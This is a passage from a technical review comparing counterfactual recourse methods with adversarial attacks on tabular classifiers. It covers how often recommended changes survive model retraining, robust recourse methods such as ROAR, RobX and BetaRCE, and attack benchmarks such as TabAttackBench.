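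The simulated panel also did not check whether a change was possible. Pal and colleagues found that DeepFool flipped the decision in at least 90% of cases on every tabular dataset, but only 10.8% of its answers also respected limits such as keeping age fixed or choosing a single category. They had not given DeepFool those limits, so this is not a fault in the attack, but it shows that a method can flip most decisions and still produce little usable advice.

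The panel also differs from the one in Leemann and colleagues' motivating example, where experts see the model's score and adjust it. In the experiment, the panel decided before the network existed and never saw a score. Real experts might defer to a favourable score, which would raise agreement for every method and could shrink the differences between them.

It is unclear how well simulated judges stand in for people. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared language models with human participants as judges of whether an edited text had really changed category, and even the best model differed from the people by 22.78% on average. That figure does not transfer to the six-method comparison, where the panel used a nearest-neighbour vote on tabular data rather than a language model reading text. But nobody checked that panel against loan officers or judges.

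The shares would also be easier to interpret with a baseline for how often the panel agrees when the network approves an ordinary person from the test set. If the panel agrees about 80% of the time, a method with a share of 80% produces counterfactuals as trustworthy as the network's usual approvals. If it agrees 99% of the time, the same share means the search is finding the network's mistakes.

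## Minimum-cost search against PGD on retrained networks

Leemann and colleagues never retrained a model, so their ranking doesn't show which method's recourse would survive retraining. Black and colleagues tested this by searching for counterfactuals on one network, training 200 slightly different versions of it, and counting how often those versions classified the counterfactuals differently from the original. On some datasets, PGD's counterfactuals had a lower cost than those from a search meant to minimise cost, and they were also more likely to survive retraining.

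### Six datasets and 200 new networks for each

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Records | Scale of the numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | Standardised |
| Seizure | Whether a brain-wave recording shows a seizure | 11,500 | Standardised |
| CTG (cardiotocography) | Whether a fetus is healthy, from a heart-rate trace | 2,126 | 0 to 1 |
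| Warfarin | Low, medium or high dose of a blood thinner | 4,819 | Standardised |
| HELOC | At least 90 days behind on payments | 10,459 | 0 to 1 |
| Taiwanese Credit | Creditworthy or not | 30,000 | 0 to 1 |

For each dataset, Black and colleagues trained a base network with one to three hidden layers and searched for a counterfactual for every record in the validation data. They then trained 100 networks on the same data with new random seeds, which change the starting weights. They trained another 100 that shared one set of starting weights, deleting a different training point for each. The invalidation rate is the share of new networks that disagree with the base network about a counterfactual, averaged over the counterfactuals.

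These two changes are about the smallest a lender could make when retraining. On HELOC, the deleted point is one of 7,844. Black and colleagues chose the changes because they are easy to control, and did not test data from a later period or a different population.

Some of the counterfactuals are not recourse in the usual sense, either because the search started from someone who already had the favourable outcome or because the counterfactual changes a brain-wave reading, which nobody can do by following advice.

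### A recourse objective with an attack's solver

Black and colleagues ran minimum-cost searches under L1 and L2 to represent the method of Wachter and colleagues. For both, they used the solver of an attack that Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, designed for images. It minimises

c · loss + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

The loss comes from the C&W attack. Black and colleagues set β to 1 for the L1 search and to 0 for the L2 search. Chen and colleagues point out that β = 0 gives the C&W formulation, so the "minimum L2" search has the same objective as C&W, although Carlini and Wagner solved it differently. The experiment did not include DeepFool, DiCE or C&W's own solver.

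The confidence κ was 0.5, so the search targeted points slightly past the decision boundary. If the solver worked with logits, this margin corresponds to an approval probability of 62% in a two-class model.

The third search runs PGD with a radius that grows until the decision flips. Black and colleagues tried ten evenly spaced radii, up to a maximum that differed between datasets. The steps at each radius add up to twice that radius, so PGD will usually end at the edge. The spacing between radii therefore determines how much margin it leaves.

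In the two-feature model f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the applicant at (0, 0) needs a change of length 1.00. If PGD follows the gradient and tries radii 0.3 apart, it fails at 0.9 and succeeds at 1.2, where the logit is 1, which happens to equal the margin in DiCE's hinge loss. With the same settings, an applicant who needed a change of 1.19 would also succeed at 1.2, but with almost no margin.

### Cost and invalidation

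The figures below come from the October 2021 version of the study by Black and colleagues. The final conference version gives the same maximum invalidation rate, 94%.

| Dataset | L2 cost, minimum L2 | L2 cost, PGD | Invalidated, one point deleted: minimum L2 | Invalidated, one point deleted: PGD | Invalidated, new seed: minimum L2 | Invalidated, new seed: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.49 | 1.02 | 36% | 28% | 56% | 61% |
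| Seizure | 8.23 | 1.36 | 64% | 94% | 77% | 94% |
| CTG | 0.06 | 0.08 | 48% | 4% | 49% | 9% |
| Warfarin | 0.54 | 0.31 | 35% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| HELOC | 0.11 | 0.32 | 55% | 4% | 61% | 11% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 2.65 | 0.75 | 27% | 4% | 72% | 24% |

Three datasets fit the trade-off between cost and robustness, with the higher-cost method having the lower invalidation rate. That method was PGD on CTG and HELOC, and minimum-cost search on Seizure.

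The trade-off does not hold on Warfarin and Taiwanese Credit, where PGD had both the lower cost and the lower invalidation rate. The results on German Credit are mixed. PGD had a much lower cost, and its counterfactuals stayed valid more often when a data point was deleted. They stayed valid slightly less often with new seeds, but the 5-point difference is about the size of the variation between retrained networks (standard deviations of 4 and 6 points).

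PGD's advantage on HELOC is probably due in large part to the wide spacing of the radii. The maximum radius was 2.1, so the radii were about 0.2 apart, while the L2 search found counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.11. For many people, even the smallest radius went well past the boundary. A finer grid would have lowered PGD's cost and probably its stability too.

### Different people in the averages

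The searches sometimes found no counterfactual, so on four of the datasets the averages in the two columns cover different people. The next table shows the share of people for whom a search succeeded, multiplied by the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid when the network was retrained with a new seed.

| Dataset | Found per 100 people: minimum L2 | Found per 100 people: PGD | Found and still valid with a new seed: minimum L2 | Found and still valid with a new seed: PGD |
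|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 84 | 90 | 37 | 35 |
| Seizure | 71 | 86 | 16 | 5 |
| CTG | 100 | 51 | 51 | 46 |
| Warfarin | 100 | 85 | 70 | 75 |
| HELOC | 100 | 100 | 39 | 89 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 100 | 100 | 28 | 76 |

Counting people for whom a method found no recourse reverses the ranking on CTG. PGD's invalidation rate was 9%, against 49% for the L2 search, but PGD found no recourse for 49 of every 100 people. The L2 search therefore left slightly more people with recourse that still worked after retraining.

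PGD's average cost on Warfarin excludes the 15% of people it failed on. Its radius could not exceed 0.50, so these people probably needed the largest changes. Leaving them out lowers the average and may explain part of PGD's cost advantage there. Taiwanese Credit is much stronger evidence against the simple trade-off, because both searches succeeded for everyone.

### How a minimum-cost search missed the minimum

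On Taiwanese Credit, the L2 search's average cost was about 3.5 times PGD's. The search's small target margin, a logit of 0.5, is unlikely to explain the difference. In a linear model, continuing past the boundary to that margin would multiply the cost by 3.5 only if the average person started about 0.2 from the boundary in logit score, which is nearly on it.

The L1 search rules out that explanation more firmly, since it used the same solver and margin as the L2 search. Its counterfactuals on Taiwanese Credit had an average L2 cost of 1.56, compared with 2.65 for the search that was supposed to minimise L2. Both searches succeeded for everyone, so the L2 search must have missed the minimum for many people.

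The same problem appeared in a later experiment. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, the minimum L2 search had an average cost of 2.84 on Taiwanese Credit, compared with 2.18 for picking the nearest real person whom the network accepted.

On German Credit and Seizure, the cause may be the same pixel limit that could have distorted C&W's results in the six-method comparison. EAD keeps every value between 0 and 1, but Black and colleagues standardised these two datasets. Seizure has 178 features. If they were normally distributed, forcing every value into that range would by itself move a person's data by an L2 distance of about 10, compared with the measured average of 8.23.

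The limit would affect the L1 search less. With β = 1, EAD resets any feature to its original value, even a negative one, if it has changed by no more than 1. But the limit cannot explain the result on Taiwanese Credit, where the features already ran from 0 to 1, and the cause there is unclear.

"Minimum-cost" describes the search's aim, so its actual cost has to be measured. On Taiwanese Credit, the minimum-cost search had a higher cost than PGD and was still more fragile, which matters for the claim that recourse methods are fragile because they minimise cost.

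### Invalidation above 50%

When the networks were retrained with new seeds, the L2 search's invalidation rate was above 50% on four of the six datasets, and PGD's reached 94% on Seizure. These rates are higher than the symmetric noise considered earlier would produce, because under that noise a counterfactual past the boundary would fail less than half the time.

A likely reason is that the search finds points that the base network accepts but few other networks do. Suppose one network in ten accepts a small pocket of points close to an applicant, and the other nine reject them. If the lender's network has this pocket, the search will end there, because the pocket contains the closest points that the network accepts. About 90% of retrained networks will then reject the applicant.

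Seizure seems especially prone to this. PGD's average cost of 1.36, spread over 178 readings, is only about a tenth of a standard deviation per reading. With that many readings, a search has many directions in which to find a pocket. Black and colleagues did not test this explanation, which resembles Freiesleben's for why the same objective so often produces errors on images.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* also found minimum L2 search fragile. It used 50 retrained networks for each type of change and searched only for people the base network had rejected. With new seeds, the search's counterfactuals failed 86.5% of the time on HELOC, 80.3% on CTG, 78.9% on Taiwanese Credit and 73.4% on German Credit, all higher than the rates Black and colleagues reported. On Adult, which Black and colleagues did not report, the rate was 50%. The experiment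 did not include PGD, so it does not test PGD's advantage.

### How well cost predicts invalidation

Black and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict each counterfactual's invalidation rate from its cost, pooling the methods and both kinds of retraining. Cost explained 17% of the variance on HELOC and between 1% and 6% on the other five datasets. They concluded that a stable counterfactual tends to cost more than the minimum, but that raising the cost "is not a reliable heuristic in deep networks".

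Margin could still matter despite the low figures, because cost also includes the distance to the boundary, which differs widely between people. If invalidation depended linearly on margin alone, and the distance to the boundary varied independently with four times the variance of the margin, cost would explain only 20% of the variance in invalidation. A straight line would also fit poorly if invalidation fell steeply as margin first increased and then levelled off.

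### Spending the cost on stability

Black and colleagues then applied Stable Neighbor Search (SNS), their method for moving a counterfactual to a more stable point nearby, to the counterfactuals found by each minimum-cost search and by PGD. Invalidation fell to between 0% and 16% in every combination they reported. The table shows the results with new seeds.

| Dataset | Minimum L2 + SNS: L2 cost | Minimum L2 + SNS: invalidated | PGD + SNS: L2 cost | PGD + SNS: invalidated |
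|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 6.23 | 6% | 3.03 | 12% |
| Seizure | 9.60 | 13% | 3.60 | 16% |
| CTG | 0.21 | 0% | 0.22 | 0% |
| Warfarin | 0.90 | 0% | 0.50 | 2% |
| HELOC | 1.71 | 0% | 1.79 | 0% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 4.68 | 4% | 2.78 | 11% |

SNS always raised the cost of the counterfactual it started from. Even so, PGD followed by SNS had a lower cost than the L2 search alone on German Credit and Seizure. Its invalidation rates were also lower, at 12% compared with 56% on German Credit and 16% compared with 77% on Seizure. On Taiwanese Credit, the costs were nearly equal, at 2.78 for PGD with SNS and 2.65 for the L2 search, but the invalidation rates were 11% and 72%. Counterfactuals that require the same amount of change from an applicant can therefore differ greatly in how often retraining invalidates them, depending on where they lie in the feature space.

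The main competitor to SNS was a search by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci that uses an autoencoder to stay close to real data. On networks retrained with new seeds, its invalidation rates ranged from 1% to 35%. Its 11% rate on Seizure was slightly better than that of SNS, but its L2 cost there was 13.66. On Taiwanese Credit, it found counterfactuals for only 14% of people.

SNS may also have moved the counterfactuals further than necessary. On HELOC, it raised the L2 search's average cost from 0.11 to 1.71. Black and colleagues had set its radius to 80% of PGD's largest radius, which is 1.68 on that dataset, so SNS apparently moved them about as far as the radius allowed. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* reports an average cost of 0.31 for the same combination on HELOC, with 97.9% of the counterfactuals staying valid under a new seed.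 The networks differed, but the comparison suggests that a much smaller radius would have given most of the protection.

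## How the kind of model change alters the result

Black and colleagues changed their networks mildly, by using a new random seed or deleting one training record. Other researchers add noise to the weights, retrain on newer data or switch to a different architecture. Any of these can be called a slight change to the model, but recourse that stays valid under one may fail under another. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured the difference by testing the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of change.

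### Eight kinds of change

They used four datasets: Breast Cancer (569 records and 30 features), Diabetes (768 and 8), Wine Quality (6,497 and 11) and HELOC (8,291 and 20). On each, they trained five base networks that differed only in their starting weights. Every method then searched for a counterfactual for each test record the base network had classed unfavourably, up to 250 records per network.

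For each base network, they built 25 changed versions of each kind, for a total of 1,000 per dataset. They did not use these changed networks to search for counterfactuals or to tune the methods.

| Kind of change | What differs from the base network | Test predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training records, redrawn at random with repeats | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Width and depth | 4.69% |
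| New initialisation | Random seed | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Optimiser and its settings | 3.10% |
| Data addition | About 5% to 20% more training records | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% fewer training records | 1.87% |
| Parameter noise | Random noise in every weight, at most 0.05 | 0.95% |

Bootstrap retraining flipped about five times as many predictions as parameter noise, and the difference in weight changes was larger still. When Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained networks from new starting weights on redrawn Breast Cancer data, the largest change in any weight was 0.62 to 0.71, over 12 times the largest noise in the benchmark. Networks with similar predictions can have very different weights, since two hidden units can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing any output. A method that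 protects recourse against small changes in each weight therefore covers brief further training of the same network, but not a new network that the lender trains from scratch.

### SCFE under each kind of change

Two methods in the benchmark, SCFE and one that returns the nearest training record the network accepts, have no protection against model change. Averaged over the eight kinds of change, SCFE's validity after model change was 67.8% on Breast Cancer, 58.6% on Diabetes, 60.2% on Wine Quality and 52.1% on HELOC.

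On the Breast Cancer dataset, 96% of SCFE's counterfactuals stayed valid after noise was added to the model's parameters, but only 50% did after the model was retrained from a new initialisation. A study that tested only one of these changes would find SCFE either very stable or valid only half the time. The averages also depend on which kinds of change are included, because each kind counts equally. A lender that retrains from scratch every year would learn more from the separate figures for new initialisations and bootstrap retraining.

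Changing the network also affected SCFE's counterfactuals much more than ordinary predictions. Across the four datasets, the changed networks disagreed with the base network on about 3% of test records but rejected about 40% of SCFE's counterfactuals. SCFE tends to stop close to the decision boundary, while most test records are probably further away. A lender's new model could therefore agree with the old one on about 97% of applicants and still reject about 40% of those who had made the changes SCFE recommended.

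### How six robust methods add stability

The other six methods look for a counterfactual that will still be valid after the model changes. They differ mainly in how they represent the changed model.

ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse) uses the worst model within a limit. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, alternate between two steps. They find the permitted change in the weights that does most harm to the current counterfactual, then take a gradient step that improves the counterfactual under that change. In the model f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, suppose each weight and the constant can move by 0.1. The worst change lowers a counterfactual's score by

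0.1 × (|x₁| + |x₂| + 1)

which would take the boundary point (0.6, 0.8) down to −0.24. For an applicant at (0, 0), the nearest point that survives every permitted change is about (0.63, 0.84), at an L2 cost of 1.05 instead of 1.00. For neural networks, ROAR relies on LIME, a tool that fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one input.

RBR (Robust Bayesian Recourse) samples points near the boundary and labels them with the current model. It summarises the accepted and rejected points as two smooth distributions and lets both shift by a limited amount. It then searches for the counterfactual with the best odds of acceptance under the worst shift.

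RobX uses only the current model, without needing a changed one. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for models that combine many decision trees. RobX computes the model's approval probability at 1,000 random points around a candidate and takes the average minus the standard deviation. If that figure is below a threshold, RobX moves the candidate towards a nearby training record that passes, until the candidate passes too. Kostrzewa and Zięba tried a "balanced" threshold, set at the median figure among favourable training records, and a stricter "robustness-first" threshold, set at the 90th percentile.

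BetaRCE (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024, *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*) trains a sample of changed models in advance and counts how many accept the candidate. It uses that count to estimate a lower limit on the share of all such models that would accept the candidate, and moves the candidate until this limit reaches a target. The benchmark used 32 bootstrap models, a target of 90% and a confidence of 95%. With these settings, all 32 models have to accept the candidate, because a single rejection would reduce the lower limit from about 94% to about 88%.

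RNCE, from *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), gives every weight in the network a range instead of a single value. It returns the nearest training record that it can prove every network within those ranges would accept. If the ranges have zero width, RNCE is the same as the nearest-neighbour baseline.

APΔS also limits how far each weight can move, but it randomly samples networks within the limit instead of covering them all. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proved that deciding exactly whether any such network would reject a counterfactual is NP-complete, so exact checks are unlikely to be practical for large networks. The benchmark sampled 1,378 networks per check. If more than 0.5% of the permitted networks reject a counterfactual, the chance that all 1,378 sampled networks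 accept it is below 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or about 0.1%.

A certificate of this kind applies only to changes within its limit. Marzari and colleagues also considered another definition of a small change, which lets the weights move by any amount as long as predictions stay the same on average and vary little on real data. They proved that neither definition covers the other, so a guarantee under one does not generally hold under the other.

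### Validity and distance

Each cell below shows validity after model change, averaged over the eight kinds of change, followed by distance. Distance is the average change per feature, with each feature's change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation.

| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE | 67.8% at 1.16 | 58.6% at 0.45 | 60.2% at 0.31 | 52.1% at 0.44 |
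| APΔS | 58.5% at 0.69 | 83.5% at 0.28 | 95.7% at 0.24 | 94.7% at 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1% at 1.10 | 81.7% at 0.54 | 76.5% at 0.33 | 66.8% at 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9% at 1.23 | 93.2% at 1.31 | 93.1% at 0.41 | 92.7% at 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% at 1.55 | 85.9% at 1.20 | 82.0% at 0.72 | 83.1% at 0.86 |
| RNCE | 98.5% at 1.57 | 97.9% at 1.34 | 98.9% at 0.86 | 99.2% at 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% at 1.86 | 99.3% at 1.13 | 97.1% at 0.53 | 97.8% at 0.92 |
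| RobX, balanced | 99.9% at 1.92 | 100.0% at 1.36 | 99.9% at 0.80 | 100.0% at 0.96 |
| RobX, robustness-first | 100.0% at 2.62 | 100.0% at 2.32 | 100.0% at 1.30 | 100.0% at 1.37 |

The RobX results fit the idea that more stable recourse requires people to move farther. Validity was at least 99.4% for every dataset and kind of model change, but the balanced version moved people 1.7 to 3.0 times as far as SCFE did. The stricter threshold increased that distance by another 36% to 71% and raised validity by at most 0.1 percentage points.

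The results for APΔS also count against the idea that counterfactuals must be farther from the original records to be more stable. Its counterfactuals were closer than SCFE's on all four datasets and more stable on three. On HELOC, they were 17% closer, and 94.7% of them stayed valid, compared with 52.1% for SCFE. One reason is that SCFE's counterfactuals were not the closest available. Kostrzewa and Zięba chose SCFE's settings for base validity and used distance only to break ties, so a more efficient search could add margin and still find closer counterfactuals.

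Breast Cancer is the exception, probably because the weight limit was so small there. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit by giving the base network one short round of further training on reserved records and recording the largest change in any weight. Breast Cancer had only 57 reserved records, which in batches of 8 gave eight steps of about 0.001 each and a limit just under 0.008. HELOC had 829 reserved records and a limit of almost 0.05, so APΔS had to leave more margin there.

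On the Breast Cancer dataset, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid after noise was added to the model's parameters, but only 16% did with a new architecture and 11% with a new initialisation. The 11% rate suggests that APΔS found counterfactuals in small regions that few other networks assign to the desired class, as the searches on the Seizure dataset seem to have done.

Comparing RNCE with the nearest-neighbour baseline isolates the effect of keeping a margin from the decision boundary. Both return real training records, but RNCE skips any record that the model might reject after a small change in its weights. This raised validity by 4 to 17 percentage points and increased distance by only 1% to 19%. RNCE's guarantee covers weight changes of at most 0.005, much less than retraining produces, so Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute its success under retraining to how they retrained rather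 than to the guarantee. Skipping records near the boundary probably helped too.

Dutta and colleagues tested margin more directly. They took FOCUS, a minimum-cost search for tree ensembles, and required an approval probability above 70% instead of 50%, which is like raising SCFE's target score from 0 to 0.85. They trained one model on half of the HELOC training data and retrained on the other half. The higher threshold raised validity from 33.0% to 98.8% and doubled the average L2 cost from 0.17 to 0.34. Adding RobX to the original search gave 99.9% validity at a cost of 0.55, so the higher threshold alone gave almost the same protection at a lower cost. However, the counterfactuals found with the higher threshold looked less like real data, and the search took longer.

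How many RobX counterfactuals stay valid depends on its threshold. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* tested RobX on a HELOC logistic regression with the lowest and highest thresholds that worked for every validation case. With the lowest, only 43% of the counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining with added data. The highest raised this to 100%, but it also raised the average L1 cost from 1.30 to 4.68.

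The benchmark did not include DiCE, but Stępka and colleagues tested it on networks trained on HELOC. Its recourse stayed valid more often than that of Growing Spheres under new architectures (91% against 86%) and new seeds (82% against 75%), but slightly less often under bootstrap retraining (78% against 79%). Growing Spheres had a lower L1 cost.

Kostrzewa and Zięba did not test any adversarial attacks, so their results do not show whether recourse methods are more fragile than attacks. C&W, DeepFool or PGD might have scored just as low as SCFE on the same networks. Black and colleagues provide the evidence that PGD's counterfactuals can survive retraining better than those of a minimum-cost search.

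### Recourse that fails before the model changes

A method can score well on validity after model change and still leave many people without usable recourse. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore also report base validity and coverage, the share of requests for which a method returns any candidate.

A method can have higher validity after model change and still provide lasting recourse for fewer requests. On Wine Quality, ROAR returned a candidate for every request, but the base network accepted only 72.8% of them. Of those accepted, 93.1% stayed valid after the model changes, so 67.8% of requests received recourse that worked before and after. The nearest-neighbour baseline had a lower validity after model change, 82.0%, but the base network accepted all its counterfactuals, so 82% of requests received recourse that worked before and after. On Breast Cancer, APΔS ran out of time on 9.6% of requests.

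ROAR's low base validity probably comes from LIME, because ROAR finds a point that LIME's linear approximation accepts but the network itself may reject. Upadhyay and colleagues found a similar result in their own test on German Credit, where the original network accepted 78% of ROAR's counterfactuals and all of SCFE's.

ROAR's results also seem to depend heavily on tuning and implementation. On Diabetes, Stępka and colleagues measured validity of only 41% to 42%, at an L1 cost almost 14 times that of Growing Spheres. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured 93.2% on the same dataset, with a distance close to RNCE's. Both teams searched for good settings, but their networks differed. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), the average change that ROAR recommended for a neural network on COMPAS was larger than the distance between the two people furthest apart in the dataset.

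### When the data changes

A lender that retrains on new data can add it to the old data or replace the old data with it. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* tested both on HELOC networks, using new records from the same population. BetaRCE, with a target of 90%, kept 93% of its counterfactuals valid when the new records were added to the old ones and 79% when they replaced them. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of model change represented in the models it samples. The paper's own method, CROCE, kept 99.9% and 97.7% valid in the same two cases at its strictest setting, but its average L1 cost was 3.25, compared with 1.86 for BetaRCE.

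Real data can change in more systematic ways. Rawal and colleagues, whose theorem links lower cost to more frequent failure, measured recourse under three real shifts:

- They trained one model on bail decisions from 1978 and another on decisions from 1980.
- They trained one on student records from Jordan and another on records from Kuwait.
- They trained one on the original German Credit data and another on a corrected version.

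The table gives the share of recourse that the second model rejected. A dash means that the method found no recourse to test.

| Model | Bail: SCFE | Bail: AR | Students: SCFE | Students: AR | Credit: SCFE | Credit: AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 97% | 66% | 77% | 4% | 8% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 100% | 3% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 1% | 0% | 76% | – | 37% | 35% |
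| Gradient-boosted trees | 0% | 0% | 57% | – | 24% | 8% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 19% | 50% | – | – | – |
| Large neural network | 0% | 0% | 30% | – | 0% | 0% |

If a search leaves everyone about equally close to a linear boundary, their recourse tends to stay valid or fail together when the boundary shifts. This can produce validity rates of 0% or 100%. A test with many retrained models would average over these shifts, but a lender deploys only one new model at a time.

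The models' accuracy did not predict these failures. The logistic regression for bail was 94% accurate on the 1978 data and its replacement was 95% accurate on the 1980 data, yet 98% of SCFE's recourse failed under the replacement. Recourse based on a causal model of the features can also fail. On the corrected credit data, none of it failed under logistic regression, but 96% failed under a random forest.

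Rawal and colleagues also simulated shifts of different sizes. Larger shifts usually invalidated more recourse, but lowering the average of both features left recourse valid. The size of a shift is therefore not enough to predict how much recourse will fail.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on real data shifts with logistic regression. On German Credit, ROAR's validity on the corrected data was 94%, compared with 54% for SCFE, at about three times the L1 cost. On small business loans in California, where the second model used later data, ROAR had higher validity than SCFE (98% compared with 31%) and a lower cost (3.14 compared with 3.57). As with APΔS, the more robust method sometimes had the lower cost.

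For recourse methods that prepare for the worst-case model change, results also depend on how the size of that change is measured. Kyaw and colleagues compared an L1 limit, which caps the total change across all weights, with an L∞ limit, which lets every weight move by the full amount at once, so the same limit can allow a much larger total change. On a German Credit network with a limit of 0.1, worst-case loss plus weighted cost averaged 1.60 under L1 and 65.5 under L∞.

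Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, avoid a fixed limit on individual weights. They use a Bayesian model, which holds a probability distribution over its weights, and prove that an update can lower a counterfactual's approval probability by at most

2√(D/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far that distribution has moved. In one test on breast cancer data, the share of data used for training rose from 95% to 96%, and D was 0.00033. The counterfactual started at a probability of 99.8%, so the bound guaranteed at least 97.2%, and the updated model gave 99.8% again. For the same counterfactual, the guarantee would fall below 50% once D exceeded about 0.12, so it is most useful for small updates.

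*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) points out that recourse can also cause the model change that invalidates it. Suppose the lender that favours pet owners advises many rejected applicants to get more pets. They do, but they are no more able to repay, so pets predict repayment less well in the next round of training data. The retrained model may then ignore pets and reject the people who followed the advice. Tests that redraw old records or change the random seed cannot detect this, because nobody in the data has acted on the recourse.

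## What attack benchmarks show about cost and carry-over between models

Security researchers also measure how large a change is and whether it works on a second model. Their results help show whether attacks generally need larger changes than recourse does, and whether extra margin helps a change carry over to another model.

### Cost and success on tabular data

TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, covers 11 datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers designed for tables. They scaled numerical features to run from 0 to 1, ran five attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and C&W with κ = 0, and used random noise as a baseline.

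The noticeability score combined the L2 size of the changes, the number of features altered, how often the changes produced an outlier, and how far they moved features that normally vary little. DeepFool had the best balance, usually flipping the decision with a change that was hard to notice. PGD was effective, but its changes were more noticeable. C&W made very small changes but sometimes failed to flip the decision.

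On the Adult dataset, average L2 changes ranged from 0.00 to 0.13 for C&W and from 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool, depending on the model. PGD's average reached 4.42 on the small neural network. The stated radius of 0.3 allows a change of at most about 3.07 (0.3 × √105), since Adult has 105 features after encoding. An average of 4.42 is consistent with a radius of 1, which He and colleagues list elsewhere as the best setting for that network.

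The combined score is flawed because an attack can get a good score by doing well on just one of the four measures. Lower is better on every measure, but He and colleagues averaged them with a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest value.

TabAttackBench presents its success rates mainly as graphs, but an earlier paper by the same team, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), gives exact figures for a smaller set of models, tested on five datasets. The table shows that paper's success rates and average L2 changes for neural networks.

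| Dataset | Model accuracy | C&W, κ = 0 | DeepFool | PGD, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.2% | 45.2% at 0.19 | 84.5% at 0.96 | 85.2% at 0.57 |
| German Credit | 79.0% | 62.0% at 0.44 | 80.7% at 1.13 | 78.7% at 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 81.1% | 72.1% at 0.25 | 80.5% at 0.46 | 80.9% at 0.51 |
| Diabetes | 75.3% | 71.9% at 0.21 | 72.7% at 0.29 | 72.7% at 0.80 |
| Breast Cancer | 97.4% | 82.8% at 0.28 | 96.9% at 1.54 | 96.9% at 1.47 |

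An attack counts as successful here if the model's final label differs from the true one. Flipping a wrong decision makes it right, which counts as a failure, so an attack that flips every decision has a success rate about equal to the model's accuracy. PGD's 85% on Adult therefore means that it flipped nearly every decision, including most of the 15% counted as failures.

#### PGD spends its whole budget

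In all these tests, PGD changed at least one feature by the full radius of 0.3. Its cost mostly reflects that radius and the number of numerical features, rather than how much change each person needed. Diabetes has eight numerical features, so moving each by 0.3 gives an L2 change of 0.85, close to the measured 0.80. Breast Cancer has 30, which gives 1.64, compared with the measured 1.47. The differences probably come from features that reached the end of their range.

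A search with fixed steps can also overshoot. In TabAttackBench, the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, became less successful on one transformer as its budget grew. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, its success fell from 100% to about 40%. TabAttackBench suggests that large steps carried the search across the boundary and back into a region the model classifies correctly. Success stayed high when the steps were smaller and there were more of them.

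#### C&W's short search

In both benchmarks, He and colleagues ran C&W for ten optimiser steps for each value of its constant c, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000. With ten steps, many searches probably ended before they reached the boundary.

The 2024 results for linear support vector machines show how a failed attack can look subtle. C&W's average change was less than 0.01 on every dataset, but its reported success was only 5% to 26%. That is close to the models' own error rates, so C&W probably flipped almost no decisions. When a search fails and the attack returns the original record, the measured change is zero.

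Failures probably lower C&W's average change on the Adult network too. If right and wrong decisions are equally easy to flip, a success rate of 45% means C&W flipped about 43% of all decisions. If the rest count as zero change, the average rises from 0.19 to about 0.43 when only flipped decisions are counted. That is still less than PGD's 0.57, but C&W may have succeeded only for the people nearest the boundary.

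#### DeepFool's long first step

DeepFool had a higher cost than PGD on three of the five networks in the 2024 study, even though it should stop almost exactly at the boundary. This is probably because those three networks output probabilities. When a model is confident, its output probability barely changes as the input moves, so DeepFool's linear approximation greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary.

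In the two-feature model f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, an applicant at (0, 0) has an approval probability of 0.7% and needs a change of length 1.00 to reach the decision boundary. DeepFool's first step has length 1.00 if it uses the logit, but about 14.8 if it uses the difference between the two class probabilities. In one COMPAS case, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences, and also changed his race. In TabAttackBench, DeepFool used logits, and its average changes on Adult were less than half as large as those on the 2024 network.

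These results undermine the idea that attacks as a class cost more. On the same Adult network, the average cost was 0.19, 0.57 or 0.96 depending on the attack, largely because of differences in settings and stopping rules. The results are also consistent with the earlier retraining experiment, in which PGD sometimes found smaller changes than a minimum-cost search.

### Whether a change fools another model

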